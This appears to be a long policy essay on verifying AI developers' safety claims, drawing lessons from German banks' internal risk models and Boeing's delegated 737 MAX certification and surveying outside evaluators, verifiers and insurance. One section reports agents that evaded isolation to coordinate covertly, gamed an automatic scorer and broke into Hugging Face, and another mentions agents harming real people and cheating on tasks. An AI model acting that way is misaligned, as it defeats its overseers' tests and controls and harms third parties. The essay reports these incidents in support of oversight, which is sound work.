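Several prominent critics think self-regulation is inadequate. Stan reports that Bill Gates has called it "not enough" for AI. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, agrees in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler, 2026) and wants some way to ensure that developers decide in the public interest. Critics usually conclude that a government agency should do this.

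Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, replies in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that an agency would be a poor overseer under present law. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, the president has controlled every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. An official who judged a model unsafe could be fired for it the next day, and one who wanted to please the president could delay a competitor of the president's friends. A body like FINRA that reported to a Treasury official would have the same problem.

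This weakens the argument that the AI authority lacks only a supervisor like the SEC, because the SEC is now under the same control. A president who wants faster AI development could use the power to approve the authority's rules as a way to weaken them. Federal supervision would still offer protections that a private body cannot, such as public notice of proposed rules and court review of decisions. But it would protect the public less than it did when commissioners were harder to dismiss.

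Gadinis does not defend the three companies' plan, however. Gadinis says developers already have internal committees, safety frameworks and outside testers, but cannot prove on their own that they follow their own procedures. For that they need a written standard from an independent board, and auditors who check companies against it. Gadinis points to OpenAI's non-profit board, which was supposed to restrain the company's chief executive but collapsed when it tried.

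The precedent comes from accounting, where the profession's own organisations set up a committee in London in 1973 to write international standards. Gadinis writes that it was "a club" for about 25 years. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's standards unless it changed. In 2001 a new board replaced the committee. Its members worked full time, gave up their ties to firms and were paid by a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but it has no say over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

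This arrangement deals with both dangers fairly well, because companies cannot dismiss a board member over a strict rule and a president cannot rewrite the rule. But the committee changed only because a public regulator, the SEC, could keep the committee's standards out of the world's largest capital market, and even then the change came 28 years after the committee was founded. The AI authority would start as the same kind of club, and with the draft order stalled, no federal body is pressing it to become independent. State governments or the European Union could do so by refusing to recognise its certificates until it does.

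The founders could also adopt much of the accounting model voluntarily. They could commit several years of funding in advance, so that none of them could punish the authority by leaving, and appoint a board with no ties to AI developers. They could let the authority write held-out tests from the beginning and publish the results, including failures by the founders. These steps don't require an executive order or an antitrust exemption. But only a law could make membership compulsory and impose real penalties, and without one, a developer that found the authority too strict could still decline to join.

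## Banks and aircraft makers that measured their own risk

No public agency would supervise the AI authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning. Banks and aircraft makers have had powerful regulators for decades, but those regulators let them measure much of their own risk, largely because the companies understood their products better than officials did. AI developers now argue that they, too, understand their products better than officials do. Investigators have been able to compare what banks and aircraft makers reported with what happened afterwards.

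### How a bank's own estimate sets its capital

A bank funds its loans partly with deposits and other debts and partly with capital, which is mostly its shareholders' money. Losses on bad loans reduce capital first, so a bank with more capital can survive larger losses. Shareholders often prefer the bank to have less capital, because they then earn the same profit on a smaller investment.

In 1988 the Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on international banking rules, set a common minimum for bank capital of 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets. Safe assets count for less than risky ones in that total, but the weights were crude, and nearly every company loan was weighted at 100 per cent. A bank that lent a company €10 million therefore needed €800,000 of capital whether the borrower was thriving or close to collapse.

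Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let a bank calculate the weights from its own estimates if its supervisor approved the models behind them. Under the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* (the initials stand for "internal ratings-based"), the calculation uses the probability that the borrower defaults within a year, the share of the money the bank would then lose, the amount owed and the time left on the loan. In the simpler version, the bank estimates only the probability of default. For each euro lent to a company:

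capital = share lost × (bad-year default rate − estimated default rate) × maturity adjustment

risk weight = capital ÷ 0.08

The bad-year default rate is the share of similar loans that would default in a year so bad that it is expected only once in a thousand years. The formula derives this rate from the bank's ordinary estimate, so a lower estimate also lowers the bad-year rate. The table applies the formula to a €10 million loan with 2.5 years to run, on which the bank would lose 45 per cent if the borrower defaulted. The risk weights come from *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), and the other figures follow from the formula.

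| Bank's estimate of default | Bad-year default rate | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00% | 14.0% | 92.32% | €739,000 |
| 0.50% | 9.8% | 69.61% | €557,000 |
| 0.10% | 3.4% | 29.65% | €237,000 |
| 0.05% | 2.0% | 19.65% | €157,000 |

A bank that lowers its estimate of a borrower's yearly chance of default from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent needs about a quarter less capital against the loan. A supervisor would have trouble proving the lower figure wrong, because among 200 such borrowers it means expecting one default a year instead of two.

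Banks gain most from understating risk when the borrower is safest. Lowering an estimated probability of default from 0.10 to 0.05 per cent cuts the risk weight by ten percentage points, while lowering it from 1 to 0.95 per cent cuts the risk weight by less than two.

### What German banks reported

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested the banks' estimates against the German central bank's register of large loans from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 had applied to use their own models. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its estimates and others whose requirements did not, and it had to estimate the chance of default for both.

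This allowed a fairly clean comparison. Suppose a company borrows from two of these banks, and only one has moved its loan to the new system. Both banks estimate the chance that the company will default within a year, but a low estimate reduces the capital required only for the bank that has moved its loan. Behn and colleagues found that estimates for the same company in the same year were 22 to 29 per cent lower when they were used to set capital requirements.

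| Average for the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Estimate determined capital | Estimate did not |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate charged | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The most awkward evidence for the banks is that they charged higher interest on the loans they had reported as safer. Behn and colleagues had to work out these rates from companies' accounts, for a much smaller set of loans, but the pattern also held when they compared loans to the same company in the same year.

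The error was largest on the loans where underestimating defaults most reduced the capital the formula required. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06 per cent would default, and 0.53 per cent did. If the banks had used actual default rates throughout, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, 76 per cent more than the rules required.

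Large banks gained most, because only they could afford to build their own risk models and get them approved. After the reform, they increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to banks that stayed with the standard weights. Basel II was therefore lenient, and it also strengthened the position of large banks. Among the 45 banks with their own models, however, the larger ones understated default rates somewhat less.

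Behn and colleagues found no evidence of outright fraud or regulatory capture. The gap came mainly from loans made after the reform, not from sudden cuts to banks' estimates for existing loans, which supervisors would have noticed. It may have arisen because staff left out unfavourable impressions that no model could check, such as doubts about a company's managers. A more innocent explanation is that the bank most optimistic about a borrower tends to offer the cheapest loan and win the business. That probably happened too, but it doesn't easily explain the higher interest rates.

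Supervisors had approved every one of these models. They examined hundreds, usually one at a time, and did not see the interest rates that would have shown the banks were understating risk. The approved models were better than the unapproved ones at predicting which borrowers would default, so the banks had the skill that regulators credited them with. But they used models that ranked borrowers well and understated the risk of nearly all of them.

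American evidence mostly agrees. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the risk estimates of 15 large banks on loans they had shared. Banks with less capital, which had more to gain from low estimates, reported lower risk for the same borrower. The largest differences could change a typical loan's risk-weighted assets by 33 per cent, although slides with the same title put the maximum at 20 per cent. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) also found that estimates varied widely among nine large American banks. Because only a few of those banks were consistently high or low, much of the disagreement may have been honest.

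The German and American studies also differ on which borrowers' risk is understated most, which matters for judging motive. Behn and colleagues found the most understatement among the safest borrowers, and attributed it to the capital formula, under which small cuts in estimated risk save the most capital for those borrowers. Plosser and Santos found that weakly capitalised banks understated risk more for risky borrowers, and attributed this to the same formula, because a bank needs a bigger cut there to save the same amount. Since the capital-saving explanation fits both patterns, neither pattern gives it much support. Both studies also found that banks short of capital report less risk, which is better evidence of a motive.

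### The output floor

Supervisors first tried to fix the models. Between 2016 and 2021 the European Central Bank reviewed those of the largest euro-area banks. The review produced more than 5,000 findings and raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12 per cent for the models reviewed, according to *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026), an analysis for the Brussels think tank CEPS. Arnal and Lannoo report that large differences between banks persisted.

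The Basel Committee had meanwhile agreed in 2017 on a limit that does not depend on finding the fault in any particular model. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own models and once with the regulators' standard weights, and must use whichever is higher:

its own calculation, or 72.5% × the standard calculation

In the Committee's example, a bank's risk-weighted assets are 76 under its own models and 140 under the standard weights. The floor is 72.5 per cent of 140, so the bank must use 101.5. At a capital requirement of 8 per cent, it needs 8.1 in capital instead of 6.1.

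The floor limits how much a bank can gain by underestimating its risk, but it does not make the estimate accurate. If a bank's loans were all like the €10 million one above, with a standard weight of 100 per cent, lowering its estimates from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent would reduce its average weight from 92.3 per cent to 72.5 per cent, compared with 69.6 per cent without the floor. The bank would still get most of the saving, but lowering its estimates further would save it nothing more. A bank whose borrowers really were that safe would have to hold more capital than their risk justified, which is the industry's best argument against the floor.

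The European Union is phasing in the floor, from 55 per cent this year to 72.5 per cent from 2030, with temporary relief for some loans until 2032 or possibly 2036. Britain will phase it in between January 2027 and January 2030, according to KPMG.

Banks are already trying to weaken the European floor. When the European Commission asked this year whether it should change the rule, the European Banking Federation supported prolonging the relief and, less strongly, lowering the floor from 72.5 per cent. In October Wilkes (2026), in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*, reported that France's banking supervisor also wanted lasting changes and that its Finnish and Dutch counterparts were resisting. Alexander (2026), in *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*, reports that a senior official at the French supervisor has since argued that repairs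 to the models have already dealt with the variation, which Arnal and Lannoo dispute. Walker (2026), in *Rewriting the output floor*, finds that making the temporary relief permanent, the option that looks most technical, would cut requirements more by 2033 than the other options under discussion.

The United States, by contrast, proposed in March 2026 to abolish most internal models for credit risk at the largest banks and keep them mainly for trading risk. According to CFi.CN's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026), a Chinese news report, the Federal Reserve plans to finish the rules by the end of the year, and the proposal would lower banks' capital requirements by about 5 per cent. American regulators would thus take most of the measuring away from banks while requiring them to hold less capital. The choice of who measures risk is separate from the choice of threshold, so a company can lose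 control of the measurement and still gain from a looser threshold.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before the airliner can carry passengers. For decades it has delegated part of this work to manufacturers' engineers. The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually, but in 2009 it authorised Boeing as an organisation, and Boeing's managers then chose which employees would check designs on the FAA's behalf. During the approval of the 737 MAX, an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this system.

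The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to raise the nose in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The first version acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, needed two different kinds of sensor reading to activate, and moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

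In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The new version could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, could activate repeatedly, and relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training said they were unaware of it. The FAA had also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

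By then the FAA had delegated to Boeing most of the certification plans through which it might have found out. It had delegated 28 of the project's 87 plans at the start and 79 of 91 by late 2016.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta led MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people.

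### What the inquiries found

The first major expert inquiry, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, included specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. It reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had spread the relevant information across many documents, and nobody had evaluated the system as a whole. The reviewers also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who acted for the FAA.

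A House of Representatives committee reached harsher conclusions in September 2020, after an 18-month investigation. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to an MCAS fault within about four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew of the test, and none of them reported it. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

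Boeing had a strong financial reason to present MCAS to the FAA as a minor addition, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required MAX pilots to train in a simulator. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury later acquitted him.

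The House committee also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists, including one over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, these decisions look more like capture than anything in the German bank study, because Boeing pressed for a particular result and officials overrode the agency's technical judgement to grant it. Bad design and concealment still explain much of the disaster, and an uncaptured regulator could also have missed MCAS.

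Although other inquiries blamed delegation, a special committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and that the FAA should improve it without dismantling it. The FAA's record after the first crash gives some support to the view that keeping work in-house does not guarantee safety. In December 2018 its staff estimated that an unrepaired MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

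### Delegation after the reform

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the employees Boeing selects, and Boeing must disclose safety-critical information about its systems. Managers who interfere with those employees face civil penalties. The FAA also may not delegate approval of a critical new design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond. Such a check might well have exposed the four-second assumption.

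The act left Boeing's employees doing much of the certification work. In 2019 the FAA's acting head had told the Senate that taking back all delegated work would require about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. If that was a yearly cost, it came to roughly $2 per passenger on U.S. airlines, which the public could have afforded. Finding 10,000 people who understood modern aircraft would have been harder, especially since many such people already worked for manufacturers.

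In February 2024, an expert panel required by the act found that Boeing had reorganised its unit to make retaliation against the FAA's representatives less likely, but that retaliation was still possible. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts, and Boeing could not produce a record of the work.

The FAA has since let Boeing resume issuing some final airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. It had stopped Boeing from issuing them for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Since September 2025, the company and the agency have issued them in alternate weeks. The FAA argued that this would free its inspectors to watch the production line, where they might catch a missing bolt earlier. Alternating weeks also lets the FAA compare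 Boeing's inspections with its own, because each should find about as many faults as the other.

### Knowing more and telling the regulator

Both cases support the claim that companies know more than their regulators. German banks could tell good borrowers from bad ones, and Boeing had the simulator result that the FAA needed. But the banks underestimated risk where low estimates let them hold less capital, and Boeing did not share its result outside the company. This knowledge is therefore a good reason to make companies share what they know with regulators, but a much weaker reason to let them decide what it means.

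Delegation can also make the argument truer over time. A National Academy of Sciences committee warned in 1980 that the FAA's technical competence was falling behind the industry's. In 1993 Congress's auditors found in *Aircraft Certification* that the agency had delegated up to 95 per cent of certification work while its staff's training had not kept up. Engineers who rarely examine new systems will find later ones harder to judge, which gives the agency more reason to delegate. Low public salaries and rapid changes in technology may also explain part of the decline.

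Bank supervision shows that a regulator can recover. The European Central Bank's review involved more than 200 inspections at banks and about 100 staff, and it forced changes that years of routine approval had not. But Behn and colleagues doubt that models written by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would learn to make the loans whose risk those models underestimated. AI developers could similarly exploit gaps in a government test whose contents they knew.

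Regulators could take a more modest approach to AI, modelled on the output floor, by letting developers make detailed measurements but setting a crude limit that developers cannot adjust. Europe's compute threshold works a little like this, because a model above it faces extra duties even if its developer's own tests look reassuring. The comparison is loose. Basel's floor is 72.5 per cent of a figure calculated with standard weights that regulators had used for years, and no regulator yet has a standard calculation of how dangerous an AI model is.

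### What nobody can count afterwards

Defaults are common and banks must report them, so Behn and colleagues could show that the banks' estimates were too low. The banks' models implied about 4,200 defaults across the roughly 238,000 yearly loan records they covered, but about 6,200 occurred. Bad luck cannot plausibly explain a gap that large lasting five years, through a recession and a recovery.

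Aircraft accidents are much rarer, but each one leaves wreckage and flight recorders and is officially investigated. Investigators needed only two crashes to identify MCAS as a cause, and regulators around the world could then ground the fleet until Boeing had fixed the system.

Some AI failures resemble these cases. A developer could predict before release how often its agents will try to enter systems without permission, and a regulator could compare the prediction with a year of incident reports. The regulator could also look for evidence like the banks' interest rates, such as a company advertising an ability to customers while denying in its safety report that the model has it. Both checks would require records that outsiders can see, like the disciplinary files economists used to study FINRA's brokers.

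The worst harms from AI would give regulators far fewer events against which to check a developer's risk estimates. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its model contributes to a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year, and the true chance is 1 in 100. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 99 per cent likely if the developer's estimate were right and 90 per cent likely if it were ten times too low. A regulator would therefore learn almost nothing from a decade without a catastrophe, and the model would have been obsolete for years by then.

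Even a catastrophe might not show whether an AI developer had measured its model's risks correctly. If someone used a chatbot's advice to make a biological weapon, investigators might never learn which model had helped, or whether the attacker would have succeeded without it. A model that escaped its developer's control might destroy or falsify the records investigators would need. No regulator can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, whereas the FAA could order airlines to stop flying the MAX.

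## Whether outsiders can build the instruments

Regulators let banks and Boeing measure much of their own risk because they doubted that anyone else could do it as well. AI developers can make a stronger case for measuring their own. A developer can study a new model for months before anyone outside sees it. It knows what went into the training data, so it can check whether a model solved a test problem or had memorized the answer. It can switch off safeguards, retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, and read the logs of thousands of agents at work. An outsider starts with the finished product and may not be able to build a good test before the model is obsolete.

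California accepted much of this argument when it passed SB 53. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that the law lets developers design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise, and relies on government bodies to verify what they report.

The argument that outsiders cannot build the instruments is that they lack access, expertise, computing resources and speed. Outsiders have now built enough instruments to test each of these claims.

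### Four instruments from outside the companies

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in November 2023, and the institute released its testing software, Inspect, for free the following year. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model may attempt them (for instance, with or without a web browser) and a "scorer" that grades the results. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Developers use it too; Anthropic built its auditing tool, Petri, on top of it. But whoever runs Inspect still chooses the tasks and the pass mark.

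METR's time horizon measures how long a task an AI agent can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers paid skilled people to attempt about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed them. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6, a model would complete 77 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 23 per cent of four-hour ones. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The measure is weak evidence of skills that software tasks don't exercise, such as helping with a biological weapon, or of whether a model will behave well.

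Epoch AI's public capabilities index covers models from dozens of developers. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. The index can also identify capable models that a compute threshold misses. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, scores 130.8, about the same as Llama 3.1 405B at 129.0. To reach the EU's compute threshold, Google would have had to train Gemma on about 62 trillion tokens, four times as many as Meta used for Llama.

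The index is less precise for the most capable models. It puts Claude Opus 5 at 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1, each with a 90 per cent interval almost six points wide. A legal threshold of 160 would fall inside both intervals, so the two companies could argue for months about whether their models had crossed it.

The newest of the four is the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It records how often AI agents cheat on their tasks in 25 scenarios, and its first results showed large differences between models.

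### How the four claims hold up

Outsiders can measure what a released model does, because anyone can pay to use it, but they have much less access to anything else. Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that a researcher can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, but cannot reproduce the largest AI models or experiment with how their developers train them. The public knows mostly what companies have chosen to disclose about these models.

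Even a government depends on goodwill for access to unreleased models. The UK institute has the skills to test them, but it cannot compel a company to share a model, and a third party can stop the tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and that the institute regained access after 17 days.

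The claim about expertise is the weakest. The AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Dean Ball, who both contributed to *Trust but Verify*, have since gone to developers, Cuéllar to Anthropic and Ball to OpenAI. Such moves make it hard to keep a pool of experts who have never worked for a developer and never will, though they don't show that anyone's judgement was corrupted.

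Expert outsiders also make mistakes. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access and added live monitoring. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Several developers had similar accidents this year, so the incident is not a reason to leave dangerous tests to them.

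Testing a model takes less computing than training one. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing for a large investigation of OpenAI's agents this summer, less than half of one per cent of the $112 million that a training run at the American threshold might cost. Most nonprofits would still struggle to find $400,000 for one investigation, and METR did not have to because OpenAI supplied the credits. Almost no one outside the companies can run experiments that require training a large model from scratch.

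Outsiders can evaluate new models quickly once a test exists. Gray Swan's tracker included models that developers had released only weeks earlier. Building a new test takes much longer, because someone has to write the tasks, pay people to attempt them and look for errors. The developer can also test a model throughout training, while an outsider may get a few days before release. This puts outsiders at a disadvantage if the test is supposed to decide whether the release goes ahead.

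So the argument from technical knowledge is strongest for unreleased models and the details of training, and fairly weak for tests of how a finished model behaves.

### What access allowed METR to find

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what an outside team could learn from inside OpenAI. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, spent six days there and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files.

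About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to leave messages in a shared software store. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they worked together on ways to fool the automatic scorer. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their reasoning suggested that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked and were less interested in stealing the answers. No one could have established this motive from Hugging Face's side of the break-in.

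Repeated access also let the team correct mistakes. The team first thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of a project, and learned only on its third visit that PHASEONE was the name of an agent that coordinated much of the work. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, then invited the team back twice and gave it more data after it pointed out gaps.

But OpenAI decided what the team would investigate. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of the company's response. It could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from what METR flagged in the text.

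Evaluators who need developers to invite them have a reason to soften their criticism, even if they are unpaid. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. It wrote that such considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting and redaction, although it stood by its findings.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

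An outside investigator also needs employees who feel free to talk. On 9 October, six weeks after METR's report, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI called it a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out, but gave no further details.

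The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that the company cited how he communicated with METR as the reason for dismissing him, and that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

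Nobody has published the messages at issue, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Under either account, an OpenAI employee who gets a call from METR now has a reason to say less. A company may have good reasons to protect some information, even from an evaluator it has invited. But if it controls who may talk, it can weaken an independent test without changing the test. Written rules on what staff may share, agreed before an investigation, would protect both the employee and the company's secrets.

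### Who pays the outsiders

An organisation that is independent of developers may still depend on others. The table includes two organisations that promote outside checks but do not yet run a major instrument.

| Organisation | Main sources of money | Interest it may bring |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | Keeping developers' goodwill; growth of British firms |
| METR | Donations, plus free computing from developers | Keeping access |
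| Epoch AI | Grants and paid work, some of it for developers | Winning further commissions |
| Gray Swan | Investors and customers | Selling AI security |
| AVERI | Foundations, individuals, an AI insurer | Demand for audits |
| Fathom | Philanthropists | Success of the verification model it promotes |

OpenAI's exclusive rights in Epoch AI's FrontierMath showed how much contract terms can matter. Personal ties deserve disclosure too. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and an OpenAI model came out best in Gray Swan's tracker. There is no sign that the two are connected, but a regulator who relied on the tracker would want to know about Kolter's ties to both companies.

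Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, founded the institute AVERI to promote audits of frontier developers. According to Fortune (2026), its funders include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that could benefit if audits became normal. AVERI also takes donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, but not from executives. Fathom says on the web page that carries Axios' *Bill spotlight* that it accepts no corporate donations.

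Governments also have commercial interests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Inspect to become the industry standard, partly because that would give British testing firms an advantage. Such an advantage would be a mild form of the entrenchment that people fear from developers.

### Regulatory markets and licensed verifiers

Since good outsiders exist, a government could require developers to use them. The most developed plan for this comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who first published it in 2019. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes two failures the plan is meant to avoid. Governments lack the technical skill to turn goals into detailed rules, and industry standards leave decisions about public values to people the public never elected.

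Their plan divides the work in the following way:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions.
2. Private regulators invent ways to achieve it, and apply for a licence by showing that their methods work.
3. The government requires each company to buy the services of a licensed regulator.
4. The government audits the regulators and makes rules to keep them honest and competing with one another.

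A private regulator for banks, for instance, might write software that continuously samples a bank's transactions. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to encourage such inventions, which they think governments are unlikely to produce. They do not claim the plan suits every case.

Legislators have taken up one version of this idea, the independent verification organisation. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire one. Connecticut has passed a law that lets a state department approve up to five in a pilot scheme. Their certificates would help a developer in court but not fully protect it. A Californian bill, SB 813, would have given developers stronger protection from lawsuits, but it failed.

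Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary system in which separate entities build the AI, test it and set the standards. This separation is attractive, but companies that expect to fail can opt out, and those are the ones the public would most want examined. Hadfield and Clark's proposal avoids this problem by requiring developers to buy regulatory services.

In August, Fortune (2026) published an argument for the FRONTIER Act that compared verifiers to the outsiders who decide whether a Boeing aircraft may fly. But Boeing's own employees did much of that checking. The comparison also leaves out that the developer hires the verifier under most of these plans.

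Gabriel Weil, a law professor and a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, considers it a serious flaw to let AI developers hire their own verifiers. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares verifiers with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of risky securities could shop for the agency that gave the most favourable rating. A verifier that wants repeat business has a similar reason to be lenient, and competition makes this worse. The government could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers, but Weil argues that it would need expertise to do so, and the reason for using private verifiers was that it lacked that expertise.

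That reply is a little too strong, because checking a sample of someone's work takes far fewer experts than doing all of it. The harder problem is that a government can judge a verifier only by results it can observe, which leaves out the rarest catastrophes.

### Making an insurer the judge

Weil would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance and have the insurers do the verifying. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that a developer's agents will do $1 billion of damage for which the developer is legally liable. The expected cost is $20 million a year. A verifier that wrongly puts the chance at 0.5 per cent still collects its fee, but an insurer that makes the same mistake might charge about $5 million a year to cover expected losses of $20 million. The insurer therefore has a strong reason to get the estimate right.

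The precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which now certifies electrical products. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they had to pay when faulty wiring burned buildings down. Manufacturers pay for its tests today. Weil argues that this works because a toaster mostly endangers the people who buy it, so they want a strict test. An AI agent, by contrast, can harm people who never chose to use it. Insurers can take account of harm to others. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) notes that an insurer covering a whole neighbourhood gains from making one house fire-resistant, because the neighbours' houses are safer too.

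Weil acknowledges that the method breaks down for the largest risks. If a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. But an insurer with $10 billion of capital can lose only that capital, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year. Weil would add public oversight of such risks, make insurers disclose their assessments, and perhaps make every frontier developer pay part of the cost when one of them causes a disaster, as American nuclear operators must.

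An insurer also pays only when someone can prove that its client is liable. If investigators could not trace an attack to a particular model, the insurer would lose nothing, however bad its assessment had been.

Weil answers the objection that insurers have no history to work from by noting that they began covering satellites and cyberattacks before they had much data. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* is less encouraging about cyber insurance, which took about 20 years to mature. Insurers learned to price the risk but never learned to verify their clients' precautions. They now face a similar problem with businesses that use AI, because they cannot see which models a client runs or whether its safeguards exist. A legal duty to disclose would help, and a frontier developer is easier to examine than thousands of its customers. But insurance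 seems better suited to a few years from now than to models already on sale.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A simpler reform keeps the auditors but stops companies from choosing them. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested it in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat already required annual audits of heavily polluting factories, but each factory picked and paid its own auditor.

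Working with the state's pollution regulator, the economists randomly assigned 473 factories either to the existing system or to a new one, and followed them for two years. The new system made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, so factories no longer paid them directly.
- Other inspectors repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
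- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

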